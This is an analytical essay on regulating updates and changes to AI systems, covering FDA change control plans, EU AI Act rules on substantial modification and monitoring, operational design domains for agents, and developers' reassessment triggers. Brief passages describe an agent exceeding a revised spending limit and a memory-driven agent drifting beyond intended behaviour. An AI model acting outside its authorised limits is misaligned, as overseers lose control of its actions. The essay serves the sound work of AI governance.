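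Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also argue that the plan greatly shortened the time before patients could benefit, since an improvement could previously take years to reach clinics. That is plausible, but they do not report how long this update took or how long a new submission would have taken, so we cannot tell how much time was saved. Fibresolve shows that a manufacturer can carry out a substantial update under a plan agreed in advance, but patients probably benefited little from getting this particular update sooner.

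### The European counterpart

The EU's AI Act contains a similar mechanism in Article 43(4). A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. But for systems that continue to learn after release, a change to the system or its performance is not substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the initial conformity assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Under point 2(f) of Annex IV, that documentation must describe the predetermined changes in detail, along with the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant with the Act.

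The description matches the first part of a US plan, and the technical solutions loosely match the protocol. Point 2(f) does not require a separate impact assessment, although the provider's general duty to manage risk partly covers this. It also doesn't include anything like the FDA's detailed questions about test data and acceptance criteria. The FDA reviews every US plan before authorising it. But for most uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so nobody outside the company has to see the plan before release.

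It is not obvious which systems "continue to learn". A tool that adjusts itself to the nurses' behaviour clearly does. But if the provider retrains the tool in its own laboratory and sends out a fixed version each quarter, the tool in the clinic does not learn, so on a plain reading the exception in Article 43(4) does not apply.

The provider may not need the exception, however, because Article 3(23) already excludes changes "foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment, whether or not the system learns. A quarterly retraining that the provider planned and assessed would therefore not count as a substantial modification. This leaves it unclear why Article 43(4) restricts the exception to learning systems. Legislators may have wanted to reassure providers of those systems, whose changes are the hardest to tie to a particular date or version. They may instead have meant to limit advance approval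 to learning systems, but this is hard to reconcile with the definition in Article 3(23).

The wording also leaves open how much planning is enough. Article 43(4) requires a documented, predetermined change, but "foreseen" could mean much less. A provider might write in its risk assessment that it will replace the underlying model "from time to time". It has foreseen the replacement in some sense, but has not tested any new model or set a pass mark for one. If that were enough, a provider could avoid reassessment with a few vague sentences, and a system that does not learn would face a looser test than one that does. Requiring a real assessment of the change in both cases would make more sense. Point 2(f) is not restricted to learning systems, so a careful provider can document its planned changes there whatever kind of system it sells.

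Under US law, a plan cannot include changes of purpose. The EU definition is less clear, because the words "foreseen or planned" apply to changes of purpose too. A provider could perhaps plan to extend a recruitment tool to promotions if it assessed both uses at the start. But promotion would then arguably already be part of the tool's assessed purpose.

### When the EU rules will apply

These questions will become pressing when the requirements for high-risk systems begin to apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, including medical devices, partly because technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to a timeline from the European Parliament's research service based partly on European Commission data. The bodies published the first harmonised standard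 for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others that month.

The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying the rules on substantial modification, and these still appear to be pending. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, caution that the supporting guidance and standards were still evolving in September. The guidelines could settle whether a provider that retrains a system in its own laboratory can rely on Article 43(4), and how detailed a plan must be before a change counts as foreseen. Until then, a provider that relies on a brief mention in its risk file risks an authority disagreeing.

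Medical device law has its own test for significant changes, so device makers need more than a plan that satisfies the AI Act. If the makers of Fibresolve sold it in the EU, they might need a new assessment for version 2 even if their AI Act documentation had described the update perfectly.

The Commission's proposed reform of medical device law would remove this obstacle by adding change control plans to the conformity assessment rules in Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation. Freyer and colleagues expect the Parliament and the Council to adopt the reform in 2027 or 2028, if they adopt it at all, and amendments are likely. If the reform is late, manufacturers could face the AI Act's requirements in August 2028 without a matching exemption in device law.

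The amended AI Act also lets the Commission reduce the overlap by limiting certain duties under the Act where a product law already gives people equivalent protection. The Commission must set out the details by 2 August 2027. This would not solve the problem. According to the text published by Osborne Clarke, the power covers duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, but not Article 43(4). It also cannot remove a reassessment that medical device law requires.

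Freyer and colleagues support the plans but expect them to help less with the most innovative devices, because manufacturers often cannot predict what changes those devices will need. They add that, in the US, a manufacturer's flexibility in practice depends on what the regulator will accept. They want the Commission and national authorities to define what evidence and monitoring a manufacturer needs when it changes software outside its plan, and what should trigger a reassessment.

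## The case for continued monitoring and periodic reassessment

A change control plan covers the provider's changes to a system, but the risk also depends on how other people use it. Suppose the clinic's tool misses 0.75 per cent of urgent messages, and the nurse who reads everything by evening catches nine in ten of those misses in time. About 0.075 per cent of urgent messages then wait too long. A year later the nurse trusts the tool, skims whatever it ranks low, and catches only half of the misses. The share of urgent messages that wait too long is now 0.375 per cent, five times as high. This can happen even if the provider retrained the tool four times that year and every version passed its tests.

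People who hold the third view therefore think a list of approved changes focuses on the wrong thing. They would let a system stay in use only while evidence from that use supports keeping it.

### The argument against regulatory lockdown

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argued for continued monitoring and periodic reassessment in *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science* eight months after the FDA first proposed change control plans. The "lockdown" in the title is a regulator's decision to authorise only the version of an algorithm it examined. They argue that the debate over locked and adaptive algorithms misses the central risks, which come from three features that predictive models share. These are covariate shift, concept drift and instability, where a small difference between two patients produces a large difference in the output.

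A locked model is just as exposed to the first two risks as an adaptive one, and it cannot adjust to them. The paper calls on regulators to ask whether a system is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly. It recommends continuous monitoring and risk assessment, with less emphasis on "ex-ante plans for future algorithm changes".

This is a good argument against relying on a plan alone, but a weaker one against having a plan at all. A test agreed in advance can stop a bad update before it affects any patient, whereas monitoring can only find the problem after release. In its current guidance, the FDA also expects manufacturers to monitor devices they update under a plan, so the two sides are closer than they were in 2019.

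### Assessing the whole system of use

*The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument the same four authors made a year earlier. It proposes that regulators evaluate the software together with the people and institutions around it, including the staff who enter the data, the doctors who respond to the output and the insurers who decide what to pay for. A regulator might approve a device on the understanding that a doctor can always overrule it, but doctors will rarely do so if an insurer pays only for what the device recommends.

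The main evidence offered for periodic reassessment is computer-aided detection for mammograms, which the US Medicare programme encouraged with payments in the early 2000s. A later study found that doctors who used the software performed no better, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it. This shows that laboratory results can be a poor guide to clinical ones. But the software seems to have helped little from the start, so the case supports testing in real conditions more directly than repeating the test every few years.

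Gerke and colleagues also return to the FDA's example of an intensive care alarm that learns to warn of instability in advance. In their version, the warning comes 15 minutes ahead. Although this looks like an improvement, staff may start to doubt the alarm and respond less often if nothing is visibly wrong with the patient when it sounds. Only a study of how staff react could show whether the new version is better.

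Under a full version of this approach, a regulator might authorise a device for particular trained users at one hospital, after examining staffing, workflow, insurance and liability law there. The paper compares this loosely with British fertility regulation, where a clinic needs a licence for certain techniques and a further approval for each patient. Authorisation would be "tentative and subject to reevaluation" even for a locked device, because the hospital around it can change.

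The paper concedes that regulators cannot do this now because they lack the expertise and resources, the politics are difficult, and nobody can fully control how people behave. The number of approvals alone would be a problem. If 100 hospitals used each of the roughly 1,450 AI devices that the FDA has authorised, the agency would have to issue 145,000 local approvals and keep them under review.

The paper's more modest suggestions are easier to accept. A regulator could require inspections, regular reviews of usage statistics, and studies of how staff respond to a device. It could also require training, as the FDA did for IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease. At the clinic, a monthly count of how many low-ranked messages the nurse opened, and for how long, would probably have revealed the skimming well before the year ended. The paper acknowledges that testing people's responses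 after every update would take time and money and might discourage useful updates. Critics make the same objection to freezing the system.

### What permission would rest on

EU law already requires part of this approach. Under *Article 72* of the AI Act, as amended and published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, providers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime so that they can evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

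Article 72 sets no interval for reviews and no result that triggers one. The provider writes the monitoring plan and, in the first instance, decides whether the findings call for action. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, which may narrow the provider's discretion. Much of the evidence has to come from deployers, so the provider has little to analyse if the clinic keeps no record of missed messages.

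It is unclear whether this duty has already begun for some products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a tracker of technology laws, gives a start date of 2 August 2026 for a group of products that includes medical devices. The requirements that providers would check these products against do not apply until August 2028, so it is hard to see what useful monitoring they could do before then.

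An approval that expires gives somebody outside the company a reason to reassess the system. When a notified body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, and at most four years for the uses listed in the AI Act. According to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 44*, the notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw a certificate early if the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not fix the problem. The provider can appeal such a decision. For most of the listed uses, however, the provider assesses its own system, so there is no certificate to expire.

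Expiry is also a slow way to catch changes. If a system leaves its assessed limits at a random point in a five-year certificate, renewal will be two and a half years away on average. At 50 urgent messages a week, a rise in the clinic's miss rate from 0.75 to 1.5 per cent would cause about 49 extra misses in that time. With a yearly review, the average delay would be six months and the extra misses about 10. An expiry date is therefore useful mainly for catching changes that monitoring fails to detect.

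*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a stricter system of digital certificates, each permitting one AI system to operate in one setting. A certificate would cover the model, the actions the system can take and the human oversight, so the clinic's certificate could include the nurse's daily reading as a condition. It would expire on a set date, and the authority could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a change in the law or evidence of drift.

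Certification would depend largely on a formula. Assessors would score each system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (its effects on third parties), control and auditability, and every score would have to reach a threshold. The formula has a slip, because Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, but a system fails if its risk score is too low. He presumably means a high score to indicate low risk. A more serious problem is that there is no agreed way to score the clinic's tool for alignment. Regulators could adopt the expiry dates and conditions without the scores.

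A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in the nuclear and rail industries have long written them. The writer divides a main claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence or a stated assumption. For the clinic, "urgent messages get a reply in time" might depend on three claims: the tool misses at most 1 urgent message in 100, a nurse reads every message the same day, and the nurse recognises most of the misses. A test supports the first claim and a staff rota supports the second. There may be no evidence for the third, and the provider might not have noticed this without writing out the argument.

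New evidence against any claim or assumption triggers a review of everything that depends on it. If the nurse goes part-time, the second claim fails, and the author has to show that the main claim still holds without it. The provider or the operator usually revises the safety case, and a regulator or independent reviewer decides whether to accept it. The AI Act does not require a safety case, although much of the technical documentation it requires could go into one. The main weakness is that the author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. A safety case also offers little protection against a hazard its author never considered, because it contains no claim about that hazard for evidence to contradict.

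### A periodic check on small updates

A provider that reassesses only after a significant change may never reassess a system that changes in small steps. In his paper for CERRE, Schnurr wants routine updates to stay outside the definition of a substantial modification, because providers might otherwise stop improving their systems to avoid the paperwork. But he recognises that a lenient rule for each update could undermine the whole scheme. He therefore suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, consider a periodic reassessment of whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification.

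Schnurr does not specify how often this should happen, who should do it or how to measure the total change. For performance, the natural comparison is with the results of the version the provider originally assessed. Tools, safeguards and human oversight have no such score, so someone would have to read a year's change log and judge how much they had changed.

He also warns that regulators should weigh the benefit against the added burden. Running the current version on the original test cases should cost fairly little, but the legal consequences could cost much more. If a check in December finds that twelve monthly updates together were substantial, it may be unclear when the clinic started using a system that needed a new conformity assessment. A provider that fears a penalty for the previous months has a motive to design a check that finds nothing. Regulators could reduce that motive by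 having the duty to reassess begin when the provider makes a prompt and honest finding.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and such companies would benefit from a lenient rule on routine updates. But Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the content, and the backstop would add to their duties.

### When somebody else changes the system

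Monitoring and reassessment depend on someone knowing that the system has changed and having the information to judge the change. Often no single organisation has both. For example, a clinic may alter the settings of a tool that one company assessed and that runs on another company's model.

Article 25 of the AI Act deals with part of this problem by moving the provider's duties to any deployer, distributor, importer or other third party that makes certain changes (activeMind.legal, *Article 25*). The table shows how this applies to several cases, most of them adapted from Schnurr's.

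| What happens | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|
| A reseller puts its own name on a high-risk recruitment tool | The reseller, though a contract may divide the work differently |
| A retailer makes a tool for ranking applicants assess its own staff for promotion, which the vendor did not plan for | Probably the retailer, because the change is likely to be a substantial modification |
| A company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general-purpose chat system | The company, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose |
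| A retailer changes the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings page | Unclear |
| A retailer retrains the tool each year on the latest applications | Unclear, and it may depend on what the vendor planned for |

A company that alters a general-purpose model itself faces a different test. Under Commission guidelines, it is presumed to become the provider of the altered model if the change takes at least a third of the computing power used to train the original. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, object that a change can greatly alter a model's behaviour while using little computing power, and that the company making it may not know how much was used to train the original. The guidelines treat the threshold as only an indication.

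A company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, often of a system it did not build. The original provider must therefore cooperate closely and supply the necessary information, technical access and help. It is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. But Article 25(4) separately requires component suppliers to agree in writing to provide such help, and it contains no equivalent exemption. Schnurr concludes that a supplier that has forbidden high-risk uses might still have to provide help for them.

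The duty to cooperate is of little use if the original provider never hears about the change. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the modifier to notify the original provider. Providers must register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but the original provider would have to look for the entry. Article 26 requires deployers to warn the provider if they have reason to think that a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, but a clinic that thinks its change is harmless would have no such reason.

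Deployers also have an incentive not to report large changes, because doing so may amount to reporting that they have become providers. Endal and colleagues, a group of compliance professionals, observe that businesses typically try to avoid becoming providers because of the extra cost, and that mistakes about a company's role can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. The original provider may therefore be least likely to hear about the most important changes.

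Suppliers of general-purpose systems have even less information. Their customers usually connect through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Schnurr thinks a supplier with many customers may find it impossible to monitor every use, and even a supplier with few customers may see little of how they use its system. For example, a supplier can't tell from a request to rank ten messages by urgency whether a nurse will read all ten afterwards.

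A system can move outside its assessed limits without anyone changing it. Schnurr's hospital ward alarm, for example, relies on another vendor's risk scores. That vendor follows the rules when it recalibrates the scores, because a change control plan covers the update. But the new scores may take both the alarm and a third vendor's system, which recommends doses of anaesthetic, outside their assessed limits. Article 72 requires each provider to analyse relevant interactions, but the hospital may be the only party that knows how the systems connect.

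### Contracts, version pinning and change notices

Companies can fill some of these gaps through contracts. A contract can require the clinic to tell the provider before it changes the tool's settings, purpose or human oversight, and require the provider to pass on what it learns from its suppliers. It can also give the provider access to records of missed messages. But a small clinic cannot negotiate much with a large software company, which may be equally limited in negotiating with the supplier of its model. Endal and colleagues describe an IT company that built chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4 and struggled to get the documentation it wanted. They blame vague contracts and poor communication by vendors for many such problems, although their evidence is a handful of cases from their own practice.

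Version pinning keeps a provider's software on one dated version of a model until the provider chooses to move, so the provider can test a new version before any patient's message reaches it. Pinning does not help if the supplier changes a filter outside the model or the clinic changes its own procedures. Suppliers also retire old versions. If a supplier gives three months' notice and a reassessment takes eight months, the provider has neither the old version nor an approved replacement for five months. Contracts should therefore guarantee at least as much notice as a reassessment takes.

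A change notice is useful only if the recipient can tell whether the change affects its own assessment. A notice of "improved performance and reliability" doesn't help the clinic do this. A better notice would identify the old and new versions, describe any new abilities, and give results for both versions on the same tests. The clinic also needs to send notices to the provider, which has no other way to learn that the nurse now works part-time. None of these measures catches a change that nobody has noticed. Detecting such changes depends on statistical tests and reports of harm.

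### After an exceedance

Suppose the clinic discovers that its tool has been cancelling appointments since an update three weeks ago. The clinic should first remove the tool's access to the calendar, without waiting to find out whether any patient has come to harm. Somebody on duty needs the authority to do this, and staff need to be able to manage without the function. If they have forgotten how to sort messages by hand, switching off the whole tool could be more dangerous than leaving it on.

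The provider can then roll back to the last assessed version, if it kept a copy of the model with its settings and filters. This works when an update caused the tool to exceed its limits. If the tool's surroundings have changed, as when the care home registered its residents, the assessed version is the one now performing badly, so the clinic has to restrict the tool's use until the provider has an assessed replacement.

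The clinic should notify the provider straight away, since other clinics probably received the same update. It also has to contact every patient whose appointment the tool cancelled, because rolling back the software will not restore a missed scan. Reporting to the authorities depends partly on whether there has been a "serious incident". In the text published by Osborne Clarke, the definition includes death and serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. If staff rebook every scan in time, the event may not qualify, even though it would be a valuable warning to other clinics. Providers could use their contracts to ask for reports of such near misses.

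Whoever now has the provider's duties must reassess the system before anyone lifts the restriction. For the clinic's tool, that means adding wrongful cancellation to the list of hazards, estimating the risk and testing possible safeguards, such as having the nurse confirm each cancellation. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the provider can extend the assessed limits to include the new function. Otherwise, the provider has to remove the function or, if the fault extends beyond that function, recall the tool. Under the Act, a recall can mean disabling the tool remotely.

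## The case for limiting uses and capabilities when a system has no fixed purpose

The clinic's provider could call a miss rate of 1 in 100 acceptable because it knew the tool would sort messages and a nurse would read them. The provider of a general-purpose assistant can test how well the assistant writes, programs or answers medical questions, but it cannot list all the settings in which people will rely on the answers. Freezing the assistant or approving its updates in advance would keep those test results valid, but the results would still not show whether the assistant was safe for a particular job.

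Some people therefore want to restrict what a system may do in each application, or to require the developer to retest a model whenever it may have become more dangerous. Many support both.

### Systems with no assessed baseline

In his paper for CERRE, Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to define their purpose. A provider decides whether a modification is substantial by comparing the changed system with the one it assessed, so without an initial assessment it has no baseline. There are also no defined limits for a use to exceed.

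In one of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. HR staff still rank job applicants by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. The assistant may now be influencing who gets a job, and the AI Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. But nobody decided to deploy it for recruitment, and neither the model nor its settings changed. An assistant could come to influence exam marking in much the same way if university teachers used it to write the sample solutions they mark exams against.

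A strict rule would make many such employers and universities the providers of high-risk systems, which Schnurr thinks would be disproportionate. But a lenient rule would let the assistant's influence grow without anyone assessing it. He asks the AI Office for guidance but doesn't suggest how strict the rule should be.

The problem is harder with agents, which plan a series of steps, carry them out with tools such as email or a calendar, and adjust the plan according to what happens. Schnurr suggests that an agent connected to a company's systems might do part of a high-risk task by itself while pursuing a broader goal. Article 25 of the AI Act, which can move the provider's duties to whoever changes a system's purpose, fits this case badly because nobody chose the new purpose.

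Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the same difficulty as a company's risk assessors see it. Assessors normally approve each new activity after seeing its full scope, but nobody can list everything a broad agent might do, and it may not do the same thing twice. The report finds that many agents never get beyond the experimental stage because assessors will not approve them. Its account of the industry is based on conversations with a selection of companies, so it doesn't show how common this is.

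### From automated driving to general models

Engineers who work on automated cars cannot list every situation on the road either, so they state the conditions in which the car should work, such as the type of road and the weather. These conditions are its operational design domain. Evidence that a car drives safely on a motorway in clear weather does not show that it can cope with city streets or snow. The car must therefore be able to recognise when it is leaving its domain, and then hand control to a driver or bring itself to a safe stop, depending on how automated it is.

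*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the idea to AI systems in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can evaluate the safety of a general model in the abstract, because it has too many possible uses and each brings its own risks. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not a generic vehicle for every purpose. In her scheme, the assessor carries out a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model. Even when two uses share a risk, its causes and consequences may differ.

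Khlaaf describes a domain under five headings:

- the application, such as health or law;
- the people involved, including users, the people whose data the system uses, and anyone who supervises it;
- the "vector", meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as the training data or the user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability;
- assets that could be lost or damaged, such as data and money.

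The assessor first chooses an application, then works through combinations of the other headings and asks what hazard each could produce. For example, the combination of training data and race matters for software that looks for skin cancer, because the software may miss cancers in patients with darker skin if the data include few of them. The assessor then estimates and reduces the risk from each hazard as in any other product assessment.

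This makes the task finite, but it is still large. Khlaaf's basic lists contain 8 kinds of people, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which give 1,064 combinations for a single application before the assessor considers any vectors. In practice an assessor would have to skip most of them, and might skip one that mattered. The assessor can use the domain to decide which uses to examine, but still has to find out how often the system fails in them, because Khlaaf leaves the estimation of probabilities to future research.

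### A domain for one agent

Khlaaf wrote her paper in March 2023, before companies used agents widely, and it has no separate heading for what a system may do on its own. An agent's domain would have to cover that. If the clinic used a general-purpose agent to rebook appointments when a doctor is away, the agent's domain might look like this:

| | What the domain allows | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
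| Tasks | Offering patients a new time when a doctor is away | The agent's instructions |
| Tools | The calendar and text messages | The clinic connects no other tools |
| Permissions | Moving an appointment by up to 14 days, but never cancelling one | The calendar software rejects any other change |
| Data | Names, phone numbers and appointment times | The agent has no access to medical records |
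| Supervision | A receptionist approves every change to a scan, up to 40 a day | The calendar software holds each change until she approves it |
| Anything else | Passing the matter to the reception desk | The agent's instructions |

The agent now has a fixed purpose, even though it is built on a general-purpose model. The clinic can say what would count as exceeding the agent's limits, and can test the agent on a few hundred past rebookings.

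Ordinary software can enforce the limits on tools, permissions and data, whatever the model does. The limit on tasks is weaker because it depends on the model following its instructions. A patient might reply to a text by asking whether to stop taking blood thinners before a scan. The agent can answer with the tools it already has, so it could give dangerous medical advice without breaking any limit that software enforces. The clinic could prevent this by restricting the agent to a few fixed messages, but then the clinic would hardly need a general-purpose model.

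A domain should also require the agent to recheck its authority before each important action. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. While the agent spends several days negotiating, somebody notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Agents can also produce requests faster than people can review them properly. The report recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, which is why the clinic's domain allows 40 approvals a day and makes the agent wait if there are more.

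Some hazards arise from interactions between agents. A patient's own agent might answer the clinic's messages, although the clinic tested its system only with people. The clinic might also have a billing agent that charges patients for late changes. If the rebooking agent moves an appointment at short notice, the billing agent might charge the patient for a change the clinic made, even though both agents stayed within their domains. Reid and colleagues conclude that companies have to test all the agents together, which is expensive because the number of possible situations grows quickly with each added agent.

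### What a narrow domain excludes

The main objection to these domains is that they exclude much of what makes an agent useful. A good receptionist handles whatever comes up, and the clinic might reasonably want an agent that does the same. Reid and colleagues report that companies usually get an agent approved by restricting its actions until it fits an ordinary risk assessment. Agents that deal with the public mostly process documents or answer questions from approved sources. The companies the researchers spoke to used more flexible agents internally, for work such as programming, where a person or a test can check the result.

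Separate assessments also make small uses uneconomic. Suppose the clinic finds 40 minor jobs for its agent, each of which would save €500 a year but cost €2,000 to assess. If the clinic wants to recover its costs within a year, it will not assess any of them, even though together they would save €20,000 a year. Staff may then use the agent for these jobs without an assessment. The clinic could assess all 40 under one broad domain for perhaps €8,000, but the broader the domain, the harder it is to say what it contains.

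A defender of narrow domains can reply that the lost uses are those with no evidence of safety. This is convincing when a mistake could injure somebody, but less so when the agent is choosing a font for the clinic's newsletter. A sensible rule would let a broad domain cover actions that are easy to reverse, and would require a separate assessment for the rest.

Reid and colleagues suggest two ways to give an agent more freedom. One is for an assessor to approve each plan before the agent carries it out, instead of approving the agent for a list of activities. The receptionist might see that the plan is to move 30 appointments and text the patients, and stop the agent before it contacts anyone. This works well for short plans. But an agent is useful partly because it changes its plan when something unexpected happens, and if every change needs approval, the receptionist may save little time.

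The report also suggests treating an agent like an apprentice, who gets more responsibility after doing simpler work well. When the risks are serious, earning that responsibility would take a long time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the agent makes a serious error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, the clinic would need to see about 3,000 tasks in a row without one. The evidence would apply only to similar tasks, and the clinic would arguably have to start again if the provider replaced the model. The report adds that an agent, unlike an apprentice, cannot be held answerable for a mistake.

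### The one-third test for modified models

An operational design domain restrains only a deployer who intends to respect it. It does not stop a criminal from using the same model to plan a cyberattack, or help anyone notice that a new model is much better at planning such attacks. For risks like these, regulators and developers try to identify when somebody must evaluate the model again.

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life.

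When a company alters somebody else's model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the threshold of a third of the original's training computing power only as an indication of whether the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

The Commission chose a relative test so that it would treat large and small models alike. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in the model, *N*, times the number of training examples, *D*. If a company trains the same model on *D*′ further examples, the ratio of new to original computing power is

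(*N* × *D*′) / (*N* × *D*) = *D*′ / *D*.

The size of the model cancels out, so a company passes the threshold when it trains on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the threshold is 5 trillion. A company that fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of its own documents uses about 1/300,000 of the original computing power.

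If a company does not know how much computing power the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. This can make the test much stricter. For example, if the original took 10²⁶ operations, not knowing that figure lowers the company's threshold from about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to 3.3 × 10²⁴.

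The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. Its *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third mark. Under the guidelines, however, a smaller modification that greatly changed a model's capabilities could still meet the underlying test, so the figure is a less firm boundary than the FAQ suggests.

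The one-third test does not apply to the original provider. The European Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large initial training run as one model, however much the provider changes it later. A provider could therefore greatly improve a model's reasoning through further training without legally creating a new model. The provider would still have to keep assessing the risks, so the important question is when that duty requires a full assessment.

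### When a developer must assess its own model again

For developers of the most advanced models, the answer is largely in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Endal and colleagues.

A signatory must carry out a full assessment of systemic risk before it releases a model, and run lighter evaluations at points it chooses in advance. These points might depend on time, training computing power, the number of people with access, the computing power the model uses to answer, or the model's "affordances", which include the tools available to it.

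A full reassessment is due when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in the model's capabilities, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
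- new evidence that the earlier evaluations were inaccurate.

If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the change. The developer must also update its report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

These conditions are much broader than a compute threshold, and they cover most ways in which a general-purpose model can become riskier. They also let the developer decide what is "material". The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies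 and expects these to continue.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or a substantially modified version of one. The law does not say how large a modification has to be. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain how they decide this in a published safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. This gives them an unfortunate incentive to write vague rules, because it is easier to catch a developer breaking a precise one.

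### The developers' own triggers

Several leading developers once used numerical triggers for new assessments. Anthropic, for example, required one after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. The developers' more recent frameworks rely mostly on judgement or fixed schedules.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every new frontier model the company plans to release, and to agents that substantially advance the state of the art, even if OpenAI uses them only internally. OpenAI must also reassess an existing model if it changes how it deploys the model so significantly, for example by letting customers fine-tune it, that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

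The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need one if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has relied largely on regular risk reports, which the company is to publish every three to six months.

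Judgement can account for things a numerical trigger misses, such as a new tool. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a company has followed a rule about "meaningful" capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many commitments were too vague for the researchers to predict what a company would do or to check whether it had complied.

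The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which comes from an earlier paper led by one of the same researchers. The study also examined only what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and some companies have revised their frameworks since. But the finding about vague wording doesn't depend much on the scoring. A framework combining the best practice from each company would have scored 54 per cent, so at least some of the vagueness was avoidable.

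### Changes that need no training

A model can become much more useful, and more dangerous, without any further training. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss company whose platform helps banks and insurers build agents for work such as investment research and customer identity checks. Unique AI gives existing models access to documents and databases and links several prompts together, but it does not alter the models, so its modification scores zero on the one-third test. The company obtained a legal opinion and concluded that it is generally a distributor rather than a provider.

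That may well be correct, because the test concerns responsibility for the model, which has not changed. Risks from new tools fall mainly under the rules on AI systems. But the strictest of those rules apply only to high-risk uses, which Unique AI excludes. An agent could therefore gain the ability to query a bank's database without triggering a new assessment of either the model or the system.

Memory can have a similar effect. Suppose the clinic lets its agent save notes about what worked. After a few patients agree to early appointments, the agent notes that mornings are popular and begins to move everyone to 8 o'clock, including patients who depend on a bus that arrives at 9. Nobody has trained the model or given it a new tool. Even brief fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards while using a tiny fraction of the computing power in the EU test.

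Developers can deal with part of this problem by testing a model with good tools and prompts from the start. The Code requires signatories to do so, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, using methods that match both its expected use and what a malicious user could do. They might add tools, fine-tune the model or give it several attempts. If it solves a dangerous task 20 per cent of the time, and its attempts are independent, it has about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A developer that reported only the 20 per cent would badly underestimate what an attacker who can try repeatedly could do.

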